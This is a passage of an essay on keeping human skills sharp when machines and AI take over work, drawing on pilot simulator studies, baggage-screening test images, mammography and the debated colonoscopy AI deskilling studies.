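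The screener's decisions on real bags take effect, while her response to an artificial threat affects only her record. Because she can't tell whether a threat is artificial until she has answered, she has to treat every threat as real. This makes the exercise harder to dismiss than an announced drill, and the feedback is immediate and correct.

The method also deals with the rarity of real bombs. A screener could work for years without seeing one and gradually stop looking carefully. Artificial threats make her overestimate how common real bombs are, but this matters less than it would on a hospital ward, because a few extra false alarms mean more bag searches, while a missed bomb could destroy an aircraft.

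A bank could do something similar by slipping old applications with known outcomes into a loan officer's queue. The method is much harder to use where people deal with the world directly, because nobody can add a fictional infant to a ward or a fictional engine failure to a flight with passengers. It also shares a weakness with simulators. The test cases include only what someone thought to put in the library, so screeners might learn to recognise the library's bombs and still miss a new design.

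Projected images help supervisors test screeners by showing who misses threats. To show that the images also maintain skill, researchers would have to compare screeners who saw many of them with similar screeners who saw few, then test both groups on threats neither had seen before.

Threat image projection also depends on people doing live work. If a machine cleared every bag, there would be no human decisions among which to hide the test cases. The method can therefore keep people alert to rare cases while they handle common ones, but it cannot replace that routine work.

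### Assigning tasks for practice

With machine-off periods, practice depends on the schedule or on the worker's own choice. An employer could instead assign tasks based on what each person needs to practise. Tomašev and colleagues propose this for systems in which AI agents divide up work and delegate it to each other or to people.

For experienced staff, they propose only an occasional task that would otherwise go to a machine, and they do not say how many tasks or how to choose them. Like Bainbridge, they worry that people who handle only the difficult exceptions will lack the awareness that routine work provides.

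Their plan for junior staff is more detailed. The system would track each person's progress and assign tasks slightly beyond their current ability. An AI agent might at first provide a template or do part of the work, then help less as the person improved. Tomašev and colleagues prefer this to having juniors shadow an AI agent, which they regard as more passive. The same kind of tracking could also help experienced staff keep their skills. If an accountant had not handled a fraud case for six months, the system could send her the next one.

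Aviation has a simpler version of this idea. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest that airlines let long-haul pilots also fly short-haul aircraft, or move them between the two fleets more often. The pilots would then get more landings without turning off an autopilot they would otherwise have left on. The military's partnerships with civilian trauma centres similarly move surgeons to where the cases are.

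*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) proposes reserving some tasks in medical education for trainees and the senior doctors who help them. A task is "non-negotiable" in this sense if it needs judgement that AI cannot replicate, or if the trainee would lose too much by not learning to do it. Other tasks can go to AI or to the trainee and AI together.

Tsim and colleagues note that in 2025 the Association of American Medical Colleges published seven guiding principles and a policy checklist for AI in training, and that institutions' policies range from bans to enthusiastic adoption. They object that such policies apply to whole groups, while each trainee decides task by task whether to use an AI tool.

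But trainees may be poor judges of what they need to practise. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Cleary and colleagues in which 157 first-year medical students examined virtual patients, and 95 to 98 percent of them overestimated their own performance. Experienced staff may judge themselves more accurately, but an employer would be safer assigning practice based on measured performance than on what people ask for.

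Neither Tomašev and colleagues nor Tsim and colleagues tested their proposals. A person's decision on an assigned task takes effect, so the closest evidence is the pilot studies, which concern handling an aircraft rather than choosing what to do.

### The risk of getting only easy cases

Tomašev and colleagues list properties of a task that affect how to delegate it, including how serious a failure would be, whether anyone can undo the result and how easily someone can check it. A cautious manager would choose practice tasks that were minor, reversible and easy to check. These are unlikely to resemble the tasks people would face if the machine failed.

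Some pilots see this problem in the advice to hand-fly when conditions allow. An anonymous contributor to *Manual handling?*, a pilots' forum thread, objects that such conditions are undemanding, unlike the stressful ones that often come before handling accidents. A pilot writing for Code7700 (2019), an aviation website, similarly argues that pilots need better hand-flying practice, not just more of it.

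These are only opinions, but evidence on stalls, in which the wings lose lift, supports them. *Flight Path Management (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2010) reports the findings of David McKenney, an airline captain who had co-chaired an FAA and industry group on the subject. In almost all the events McKenney described, the aircraft was on an instrument approach with the autopilot and autothrottle engaged. Few pilots, if any, had trained for a stall with the autopilot on. A pilot who chooses to disconnect the autopilot on a clear day practises handling the aircraft but gets no practice at noticing that the automation has let the speed fall.

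Choosing practice cases at random would stop managers from picking only easy ones and would keep the base rates right. But a small random sample would contain few difficult cases, and sometimes none. Random selection would also be unsafe in some jobs. For example, no airline would have a pilot hand-fly through a storm just because that flight was randomly selected.

For this reason, the third view still requires simulators. Rosenkrans describes an Airbus exercise in which four instructor pilots, none of whom had experienced a real stall in airline service, learned a new recovery procedure. After half an hour in a classroom and three hours in a simulator, they took a real A320 to the edge of a stall or into one. One stalled the aircraft a second time, and some failed to recognise the shaking that can come before a stall at high altitude. The exercise was very small and the pilots knew what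 was coming, but it shows how simulators can prepare people for events that nobody would allow on a scheduled flight.

### The risk of careless answers

Parallel decisions have a different weakness. People may stop trying once they realise that nobody uses their answers. If the bank will discard a loan officer's verdicts on forty applications, the officer could save time by glancing at each one and guessing, and the bank's records would still show forty practice decisions. Tsim and colleagues describe a similar danger for trainees who share a task with AI but engage only passively, and they think supervisors would find it hard to detect.

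Employers could require experts to give detailed reasons for their judgements, or to imagine in advance how a decision might fail, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest. Writing a sensible explanation is harder than clicking a button, though the expert could have an AI system write it. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that people who are asked too often to check a machine's work may start approving it by habit. Too many requests for reasons could have a similar effect.

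Employers could also score the answers against actual outcomes and tell people how they were doing. This would expose guessing, at least where the outcomes became known within a reasonable time.

The bank could also let some of its officers' answers count, for example by telling them that their verdict will decide one application in ten, without saying which. Officers would then have reason to take the same care over every application, as baggage screeners do with every bag. But the bank would have to accept the officer's decision in those cases even when the machine would have made a better one, and some applicants would be worse off as a result.

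## Whether rehearsed skill survives surprise and real stakes

If practice were less effective without real consequences, the bank would have good reason to let its officers' answers count. Critics of simulators think it is less effective, and they add that people in a drill usually know what is about to happen. A pilot whose engine fails on a real flight gets no warning, and everyone on board depends on the response. If skills maintained through drills fail under those conditions, a competence rule that relies on drills will certify people who can't do the real job.

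Surprise and stakes are separate problems for simulators. An instructor can keep the next failure secret, but a drill with real consequences would involve a real decision.

### The same emergency with and without warning

Airline pilots practise a standard list of emergencies, and they usually know which ones a session will cover. *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013) tested whether their skills hold up when they do not know what is coming. Eighteen pilots faced three emergencies, each in its familiar training form and also when they did not expect it. The emergencies were a stall, an engine failure on take-off, and wind shear, a sudden change in the wind that can make an aircraft lose speed near the ground (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023, *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*).

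The pilots responded correctly and much like one another when the emergency came in its familiar form. They were slower when it came without warning, and their responses were less appropriate and varied widely.

The three emergencies call for different first moves. A pilot has to lower the nose in a stall, raise it and apply full power in wind shear, and keep the aircraft straight after an engine failure on take-off. Falling airspeed can mean either a stall or wind shear, so a pilot who doesn't know which is coming has to identify the problem before acting. Casner and colleagues suspected that routine drills give pilots plenty of practice at the response but little at recognising the problem. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2* describes how much expectation helps on a simulated take-off, where pilots quickly interpret the slightest abnormality as an engine failure.

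A second experiment measured the effect of surprise more closely. Landman, Groen and colleagues, in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, put 20 airline pilots through the same simulated stall twice. The pilots first practised recovering from eight upsets, repeating the last one until they got it right. In one test, the researchers told them they would stall on reaching a landmark. In the other, the pilots believed the stall exercises were over and a new part of the study, on illusions of motion, had begun. An experimenter asked them to rate how sick they felt on a scale placed low in the cockpit, and while they were looking at it, a strong tailwind cut their airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds. Half the pilots had the surprise test first.

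| Step in the recovery | Pilots who did it with warning | Pilots who did it without warning |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the autothrottle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose before rolling hard or using strong rudder | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Keep the nose down long enough to avoid a second stall warning | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Pilots did worse on every step when surprised, and no pilot met more of the criteria in the surprise test than in the test with warning. All of them still recovered the aircraft without coming near its safety limits. Many missed steps even with warning, so they had not fully mastered the procedure, and Landman and colleagues could not rule out that thorough training would have protected them from the effects of surprise.

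Fear does not seem to explain the result. The pilots reported about the same anxiety in both tests, and their heart rates rose by about 14 beats a minute each time. One pilot said he had a different "mental image" of the task and had to switch. If his account is right, the difficulty was in working out what was happening, which is a cognitive part of the skill.

Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, got a similar result with 45 airline pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator. They briefed the pilots on stall recovery, then told them that the next flight was only to get used to the simulator. A severe tailwind stalled the aircraft on the approach. Fewer than a quarter of the pilots strictly followed the procedure, and fewer than half held the nose down until the stall warning stopped. The study had no comparison in which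 pilots expected the stall, and the pilots apparently had not yet practised the procedure that day, so some may have done just as badly without the surprise.

### A drill that taught the wrong response

On February 12, 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, and crashed into a house. According to Sturgess (2023), the crash killed all 49 people on board and one person in the house. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, had activated, and the captain responded by pulling back on the column. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle. Pushing forward reduces the angle, while pulling back makes it steeper.

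For years, airline drills rewarded pilots for keeping the nose up. Roger Cox, a former NTSB investigator and airline pilot, explains in Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* that older simulators could not reproduce a full stall. Pilots therefore practised recovering at the first warning and passed if they added power and lost no altitude. That can work before the wing stalls, but once it has stalled, the pilot has to give up altitude to recover.

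Cox had assumed that nobody mistook this exercise for real stall recovery, because most pilots of his generation had stalled and spun military aircraft. He changed his mind after a cargo DC-8 crashed on a test flight in 1996, killing all six people aboard. The crew stalled the plane on purpose, and both pilots left the nose high as the plane fell. A senior manager had insisted that crews recover with power instead of by lowering the nose, and the company's simulator was too crude to show that he was wrong.

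Bürki-Cohen explains the Colgan crash differently in *Technical Challenges of Upset Recovery Training*, writing that the captain appears to have given in to an instinct to get away from the ground. Both explanations fit what he did, and both may be true. The DC-8 crash is better evidence that bad training can be dangerous on its own, because the crew stalled the plane deliberately and so was not caught off guard. It also weakens the argument for real experience, because the pilot in command had a military background like Cox's but made the same mistake.

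Pilots could pass the old test with either a good habit or a bad one. A former airline instructor, commenting on Cox's column, says that in the 1990s he ignored company policy and taught pilots to reduce the wing's angle first. His pilots passed the same test as those taught the company's method. An airline could therefore have met a competence rule based on that test while teaching its pilots a dangerous response.

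Regulators and airlines responded by improving the drills. After the NTSB called for more realistic simulators and for training in full, unexpected stalls, the FAA issued new guidance in 2012 and changed its training rules in 2013. Trainers quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation wanted to drop fixed limits on altitude loss, and one airline began most of its stall exercises with the autopilot on, which is how real stalls often begin. By Cox's count, stalls caused accidents to four large jets and 16 turboprops in the United States between 1996 and 2008. He says that no US airline pilot has had an accident through mishandling a stall since 2009.

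That record is encouraging, but the two counts don't cover quite the same thing, and the training was not the only change. Congress also raised the flight hours required of most new airline pilots. Still, the reform had pilots practice in simulators, not on passenger flights.

Some instructors feared that the new exercises would teach pilots to respond late, because practising a full stall may mean flying past alarms that call for immediate action on a real flight. Landman, Mol and colleagues tested this with 40 airline pilots in *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative*. Half flew into each stall themselves, ignoring the earlier alarms. The other half started from a paused simulation and recovered as soon as it began to run.

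When an unexpected stall followed, both groups reacted in about two and a half seconds. The pilots who had flown through the alarms may have been slightly better at recognising a stall from its signs, though this could be due to chance. They reported feeling more time pressure. So an unrealistic element in a drill is not always harmful, at least when the test comes straight after the training.

### Drills without a script

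If pilots struggle with surprises because their drills are predictable, less predictable drills should help. A Dutch experiment published in 2018 tested this with another 20 airline pilots, assigned to two groups largely at random. The pilots flew a simulator that behaved like a light twin-propeller aircraft, a type largely unfamiliar to them. Each practised for about half an hour on three problems: an engine failure during take-off, an engine failure on a low pass over the runway, and a rudder failure.

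One group practised in the usual way. The instructor told them what would fail and how to respond, and they repeated one kind of failure several times before moving on to the next. The other group knew only that something would go wrong. The kinds of failure alternated, and the side, the timing and the wind kept changing. After each new problem, the instructor explained what it had been, and the pilots tried a variation. This group took longer to identify the failures during practice.

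Both groups then flew a circuit from a different airport. The right engine slowly lost most of its power after the start of the take-off run, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The uneven thrust tended to turn and roll the aircraft towards the weak side. The pilot could hold it level only above about 80 knots, and adding power on the good engine at low speed made the problem worse. Nobody had practised landing in this state, so the pilots had to work out that they should keep their speed up or use little power.

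Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten who had practised in the usual way. Four of the other eight in the second group lost control in the air. The pilots with varied practice were using about 19 percent throttle when they slowed to 80 knots, compared with 56 percent in the other group, which suggests they understood the danger better.

This is a striking difference for so little training, but the experiment was small and the test came on the same day. It measured how practice affects learning, so it leaves open whether varied drills also preserve a skill for longer. The benefit also did not extend to every surprise. In another test, the airspeed display slowly began to read too low, a fault unrelated to the practice. The group with varied practice took an average of 118 seconds to name the fault and the other group took 136, a difference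 that could easily be due to chance. The pilots had probably learned more about uneven thrust, not how to deal with unexpected events in general.

A more general technique may also help. In *Startle Effect Management*, a study for EASA, the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) taught 40 volunteer KLM pilots a simple routine for regaining their composure after an unexpected event. Pilots who used it were better at gathering information before they acted. A classroom lesson followed by simulator coaching worked better than the lesson alone, but NLR concluded that pilots would need more repetition for the effect to last.

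### How far a simulator can surprise people

All these tests took place in simulators, and the pilots performed worse without warning, so a simulator can provide at least some surprise. The tests show that skill from a predictable exercise can break down in an unpredictable one, and the obvious response is to make the exercises less predictable. They are evidence against predictable drills, which are common, more than against drills in general.

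For the same reason, we can't tell from the tests how well pilots trained this way would handle a real emergency. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, describes one real case that looks similar, in which the crew did not complete the recovery after a stall warning. The warning came back several times, and the aircraft pitched up and down enough to cause minor injuries. But one flight is not enough to establish how often this happens or which kind of training would have prevented it.

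Startle may be harder to reproduce than surprise. According to Diarra and colleagues, surprise comes from a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive, while startle is an automatic bodily reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. Startle can disrupt simple movements for about three seconds and complex ones for up to ten. Landman and colleagues' first experiment produced a lot of surprise but only moderate startle. Pilots in a simulator know that a loud bang doesn't mean an engine has exploded, which may make it less startling.

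Real flying would not clearly prepare pilots better for surprise. Surprise affected the pilots in that experiment even though they averaged almost 7,000 flight hours and had all been on duty in the previous week. A Volpe Center report for the FAA found that pilots regularly meet malfunctions on normal flights, which gives them some practice at small surprises. But the Flight Safety Foundation observes that the critical events in recent accidents were highly unusual, so few pilots will have met them before.

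It will always be hard to recreate in a simulator the surprise of having any problem at all, because people who enter one know that something is likely to go wrong. On an ordinary flight, they have good reason to think that nothing will. Landman and colleagues had to invent a second study to mislead their pilots, and a trick like that works only a few times.

### Looking for something that is almost never there

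Research on visual search suggests that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

Professionals show the same effect. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped the mammograms of 50 women with breast cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening workload, spreading them over nine months so that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a separate session, in which half the women had cancer, and missed 12 percent.

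A regulator that tested these radiologists in the separate session would have concluded that they miss about one cancer in eight, but in their daily work they missed nearly one in three. The radiologists evidently had the skill but used it less effectively where cancers were rare. A test with a high share of positive cases may therefore overstate how well people do on the job.

In visual search, practising with unrealistically frequent targets can correct a fault that real work creates. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that when targets were rare, volunteers became more reluctant to report them, so they missed more targets but raised fewer false alarms. Short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback reduced the misses when targets became rare again. This partly answers the worry that concentrated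 exercises teach people to raise too many alarms, because ordinary work seems to make them raise fewer. However, the volunteers in these experiments were not professionals.

### Decisions that affect nobody

The separate session in the mammogram study differed from the clinic in how common cancer was, and the radiologists also knew that their answers in it would not affect a patient. They still missed fewer cancers in that session, so real consequences were evidently not enough to make them do better in the clinic.

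An earlier study found the opposite pattern. *The "Laboratory" Effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) compared nine experienced radiologists' readings of screening mammograms in the clinic with their later readings of the same mammograms in a laboratory study. In the clinic, they were more accurate on average and differed less from one another. Gur and colleagues concluded that laboratory studies may be a poor guide to how well radiologists perform at work and how much they vary.

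One explanation is that the radiologists took more care over real patients. But the clinic and the laboratory also differed in other ways, including the mix of cases and the work routine. The choice of cases might also have favoured the clinic, because a hospital most easily learns of a cancer when the original reader catches it. Neither study isolated the effect of stakes, and their opposite results show that performance in one setting is hard to infer from performance in the other.

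Moral choices provide a more direct comparison. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) asked participants to choose between letting five mice receive a painful electric shock and pressing a button to send the shock to a single mouse in another cage. One group faced real mice and believed the shock was real, although no mouse received one. Another group only said what they would do. Of those facing real mice, 84 percent pressed the button, while 66 percent of the other group said they would. People's answers to other hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did with the real mice.

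This is good evidence that people can choose differently when they think something depends on their choice. The implications for skill are less clear, because there is no agreed right answer about the mice and nobody had trained for the decision. A loan officer who is more lenient in an exercise than at work may still be able to judge a borrower.

Stakes can affect a professional decision in another way, by determining how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that failing to recall a woman with cancer is M times as bad as recalling a healthy woman for further tests. A radiologist who thinks there is a probability p of cancer should recall the patient when

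p × M > (1 − p) × 1, or p > 1 / (1 + M)

If a missed cancer is 49 times as bad as a needless recall, she should recall anyone with more than a 2 percent chance of having it. An exercise that counts correct answers treats both mistakes as equally bad, so M is 1 and she would score best by recalling only patients with more than a 50 percent chance. The figures are invented, but they show how a drill can reward the wrong decision even when its images are perfect and its feedback is correct. A month of such practice might make her too reluctant to recall patients, even if she still reads scans as well as before.

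The designers could correct this by deducting 49 points for a missed cancer and one for a needless recall. They would have to choose the weights in advance, which is harder in some jobs than in others. But part of what real stakes provide is information about how much each error matters, and an exercise can provide that without putting anyone at risk.

### Practising under pressure

The other part is emotional. Bürki-Cohen writes about a "simulator mindset", in which people behave less seriously because they know they are safe. She recommends that crews treat the simulator like an aircraft by wearing their harnesses, leaving their phones alone and flying the whole trip without pausing. Poor simulated radio traffic is one of the biggest obstacles, because an instructor has to voice every controller and rarely has time to imitate other aircraft. She concedes that it may be impossible to reproduce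 exactly what a pilot would feel in a real upset. She also considers the simulator's safety a major advantage, since training in real aircraft has killed people.

A drill may be useful without reproducing the full danger. In *Reality-Based Practice under Pressure Improves Handgun Shooting Performance of Police Officers*, Oudejans (2008) trained 17 Dutch police officers in three one-hour sessions. Nine practised against an opponent who fired back with cartridges of coloured soap, which sting. The other eight fired the same number of rounds at cardboard targets. Before the training, both groups shot less accurately at an opponent who fired back than at cardboard. Afterwards, the officers who had practised against an opponent shot about as accurately at one who fired back as at cardboard, while the others' accuracy still dropped as much as before.

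The group that fired at cardboard had regular practice with immediate feedback, yet this did not prepare them well enough for an opponent. That supports the critics' view that calm drills leave something out. But the officers who overcame the problem did so by training with soap cartridges, not in gunfights, so the result favours more demanding drills over real decisions.

In *Training with Anxiety*, Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011) ran a similar experiment with 27 officers and tested them again four months later. Those who had trained under pressure had kept the benefit. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing maintenance, although it measured how long a training effect lasted and did not compare ways of keeping up an old skill. *Pressure Training for Performance Domains* (Low, Sandercock and colleagues, 2021) pooled experiments on athletes and police officers and found that people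 who trained under pressure generally performed better under pressure than people who trained without it.

Most of these experiments were small and tested physical skills such as shooting. The tests also usually applied the same kind of pressure as the training, so people who had trained under pressure may just have got used to that kind. Stinging soap is far less dangerous than real bullets, and nobody knows how much of the benefit would carry over to a gunfight. It is also unclear what the equivalent training would be for a loan officer or a radiologist, whose mistakes hurt someone else, usually much later. An employer could have colleagues watch them or tie their pay to the results of an exercise, but they would then worry about their own reputation or income instead of the borrower or the patient.

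### Deciding differently and losing the skill

Critics who object that rehearsal lacks real stakes tend to confuse the claim that people decide differently when nothing depends on the decision with the claim that people who practise without stakes lose the skill. A pianist may play differently alone than in front of an audience, but practising alone still keeps her able to play the piece.

The mouse experiment directly supports the first claim, and the difference between the clinic and the laboratory is consistent with it. The claim gives regulators a reason to distrust tests without consequences, because these may measure how people behave when they know it is only a test. The two mammogram studies show that the error can go in either direction.

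There is no direct evidence for the second claim. None of the studies described here compared how well people kept an existing skill when some practised with real consequences and others without. The limited evidence on drills points the other way for physical procedures. In the Illinois trial, pilots who had practised in simulators, where a mistake could hurt nobody, did at least as well in a real aircraft as pilots who had practised in one.

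The second claim could still be true of judgement if people stop trying when nobody uses their answers. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expertise include practice and feedback but not stakes, so their theory would predict harm only if the lack of stakes made the practice worse. That doesn't always happen. In the Dutch experiment on varied drills, both groups rated their practice near the top of a scale of interest and enjoyment. But they were volunteers trying something new for half an hour, and an officer in the tenth year of practising on old loan files might be less interested.

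A bank could test the claim fairly cheaply. It could give all its loan officers the same applications to judge before they saw the machine's answer, and tell half of them, truthfully, that some of their verdicts would take effect. All the officers would get the same feedback, so only the stakes would differ. After a year, the bank could let all of them decide a set of real applications and compare the two groups. If the officers whose verdicts had counted did clearly better, that would be a reason to give people real authority for the sake of their skills. If the two groups did equally well, parallel decisions that never took effect would be enough to maintain this skill.

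## Whether supervising an AI counts as practice

All the officers in that trial would still have to judge every application themselves, so the bank would save no labour. It would save a great deal if they could stay competent by watching the AI make decisions, or by reading its decisions and approving them. Many people who work with AI will spend their days this way anyway. If supervising preserved their skills, organisations could meet a competence rule with almost no extra work, and they wouldn't need to run drills or reserve a share of real decisions for people.

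There is a case for counting supervision as practice, because a supervisor sees real cases in the proportions in which they occur, and sees them change as the work changes. That is most of what critics find missing in simulators. But she does not have to work out the answer herself. Bainbridge thought people keep knowledge ready only by using it often, and a supervisor who reads the AI's verdict and finds it reasonable may be using very little of her knowledge.

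A good machine also gives the radiologist little reason to try harder. Suppose again that she is right about 90 percent of scans and the machine is right about 95 percent. If she approves everything, 95 percent of the final answers are right. If she works out each scan herself and overrules the machine whenever they disagree, the figure drops to 90 percent. She can do better than the machine only if she can tell which disagreements she is right about. Until she can, a hospital that judges her by results rewards her for approving everything.

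### Pilots who had supervised for years

Airline pilots have long supervised automation, and their procedures call for them to do it actively. When the flight management computer, which navigates along a programmed route, calculates a new point to start the descent, the crew should check it with their own rough calculation. When the computer turns the aircraft onto a new course, they should check the course against the chart. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested what pilots could still do themselves after years of supervising automation.

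In the study, 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots flew into Memphis in a NASA simulator. Most had never been there. They averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. A second pilot sat beside each of them and did whatever they asked, but did not point out mistakes.

The pilots' hand control was largely intact, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with the autopilot and the flight director both off. When the pilots flew the arrival with both off, they left the assigned course on one occasion out of 48 and missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots on seven. With the autopilot on, they missed the speed on four, a difference that could be due to chance.

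This seems to conflict with Ebbatson's finding that pilots with less recent practice held their speed less steadily. But Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter operationally, so their pilots could have become less precise without failing the test. Casner and colleagues do describe some "rustiness".

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the computer, using radio beacons on the ground. They had all practised this thoroughly in early training but no longer did.

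| Task without the flight management computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Find the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the approach | 6 of 16 |

Four pilots also failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot got through the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without any of these errors. Nearly all the pilots could still work the old equipment, but they made errors because they lost track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next. The computer normally keeps track of this for them, and they are supposed to follow along.

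In a third test, Casner and colleagues examined whether the pilots could recognise faults. They secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then gave the pilots a lagging altimeter, a skewed heading indicator and false airspeed readings throughout the cockpit. Almost every pilot noticed each time that something was wrong, but many did not work out what to do about it. The five who never looked at the other altimeters all strayed from their altitude. During the airspeed failure, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

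Seven of the sixteen pilots said their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the other nine on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training covers only a few familiar failures, which would fit their earlier finding that pilots struggle when an emergency they have practiced happens without warning. With so few pilots, though, the comparison could have revealed only a large advantage.

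The study concerns retention, because the pilots had all learned these skills once. It has no scores from when they last navigated by beacon and no comparison group that had kept practising, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost. Some pilots who had kept practising might also have made errors at an unfamiliar airport. Even so, 15 of 16 very experienced pilots made at least one navigation error, which is evidence against the idea that ordinary monitoring maintains this skill.

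### Minds that wander

Monitoring may not have helped these pilots keep their skills because they were not really paying attention. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked them whether they were thinking about the task at hand, about the flight more generally, or about something else. They were thinking about something else 20 percent of the time when the computer was navigating and 5 percent of the time when it was not.

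Pilots whose thoughts drifted more often made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30 percent of the differences in errors between pilots. Mind-wandering correlated more strongly, at 0.76, with the number of stall warnings during the airspeed failure. Casner and colleagues argue that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they don't. If so, supervision can count as practice for people who pay attention.

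The correlation cannot establish this. Some pilots may be more distractible than others, and so both daydream more and miss more steps, regardless of how much skill they have kept. Sixteen people are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By a standard calculation, the true correlation for navigation errors could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.83.

### Endoscopists who went on working unaided

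The pilots had stopped navigating by beacon altogether, so disuse could explain their errors. Disuse is a less obvious explanation for the findings of the best-known study of AI and skill loss, which Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published in 2025. The study looked at colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI system analyzes the same video and marks anything that looks like a growth.

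According to Zhou's summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), the study covered 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average. After the centres introduced AI in late 2021, the date of each examination determined whether the doctor had AI. Budzyń and colleagues compared only the examinations without AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after.

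The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The plausible range for this drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

These numbers work out at about 42 unaided examinations per doctor before and 34 after, so the doctors were hardly out of practice. If AI caused the fall, it did so while they were still making real decisions without it for nearly half of their patients. That would count against the view that a small share of real work is enough to keep a skill, since even a large share had not prevented the fall.

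A change of habit would explain this better than forgetting. A doctor who gets used to the markings may start waiting for them instead of searching the whole image, and may keep doing so when the AI is off. In a letter about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the image when they had AI. In another letter in the same issue, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors with AI may shift their effort from spotting growths to other tasks, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They consider this harmful only if the hospital lets the unaided skill lapse.

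If habit is the cause, the doctors could still recognise an adenoma but had stopped looking as widely. That would be a smaller problem for a competence rule, since people can probably change a habit faster than they can rebuild a skill. But the doctors presumably knew when the AI was off, and this apparently didn't restore their old way of searching.

### Whether AI caused the fall

The study has drawn much criticism. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the doctors' workload rose sharply, from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have been tired or spent less time on each patient. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou says could significantly affect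 how many adenomas they found. This seems the most serious objection, because it offers another cause that would have produced the same fall in detection. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months.

Zhou's main worry is that the two groups of patients differed. Chance alone may not have decided which patients were examined without AI in the second period. The first group contained more women (62 percent against 55), but men were more likely to have adenomas, so this difference should have raised the detection rate in the second period rather than lowered it. After adjusting for the patients' age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma had fallen by about 31 percent. Adjustment cannot remove differences that nobody measured, however. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that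 the time of year might have mattered.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the study's secondary measures did not decline significantly, which they consider hard to reconcile with real skill loss. The data only partly support this view. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20 percent, almost the same as the relative drop in the detection rate. This decline may have missed statistical significance only because the study was too small. The rate of advanced adenomas, however, barely changed (0.062 against 0.063). If the doctors did miss more adenomas, they seem to have missed less dangerous ones.

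Budzyń and colleagues replied to the letters that they had meant to generate a hypothesis, which now needed proper trials. They also suggested that trials of AI in colonoscopy may exaggerate how much it helps. These trials compare examinations with AI to examinations without it, often by the same doctors, and using AI may have made those doctors worse at working without it.

### Two later studies that found no loss

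*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at a single Japanese centre for three years. The centre had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so the doctors worked both with and without it, as the Polish doctors did. The study included 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), and the analysis covered 4,712 patients, half of them examined with AI. The endoscopists' detection rate without AI did not decline. Those who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI was installed kept improving in their unaided examinations, and the others showed no clear change.

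Doctors may improve over three years anyway, so a larger gain from experience could have hidden a small loss due to AI. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. Doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers in the examinations without AI. Patients were not randomly assigned, so the group examined without AI may simply have included more people with cancer. If the letter is right, though, a doctor who works with AI is practising a narrower task than she would face alone.

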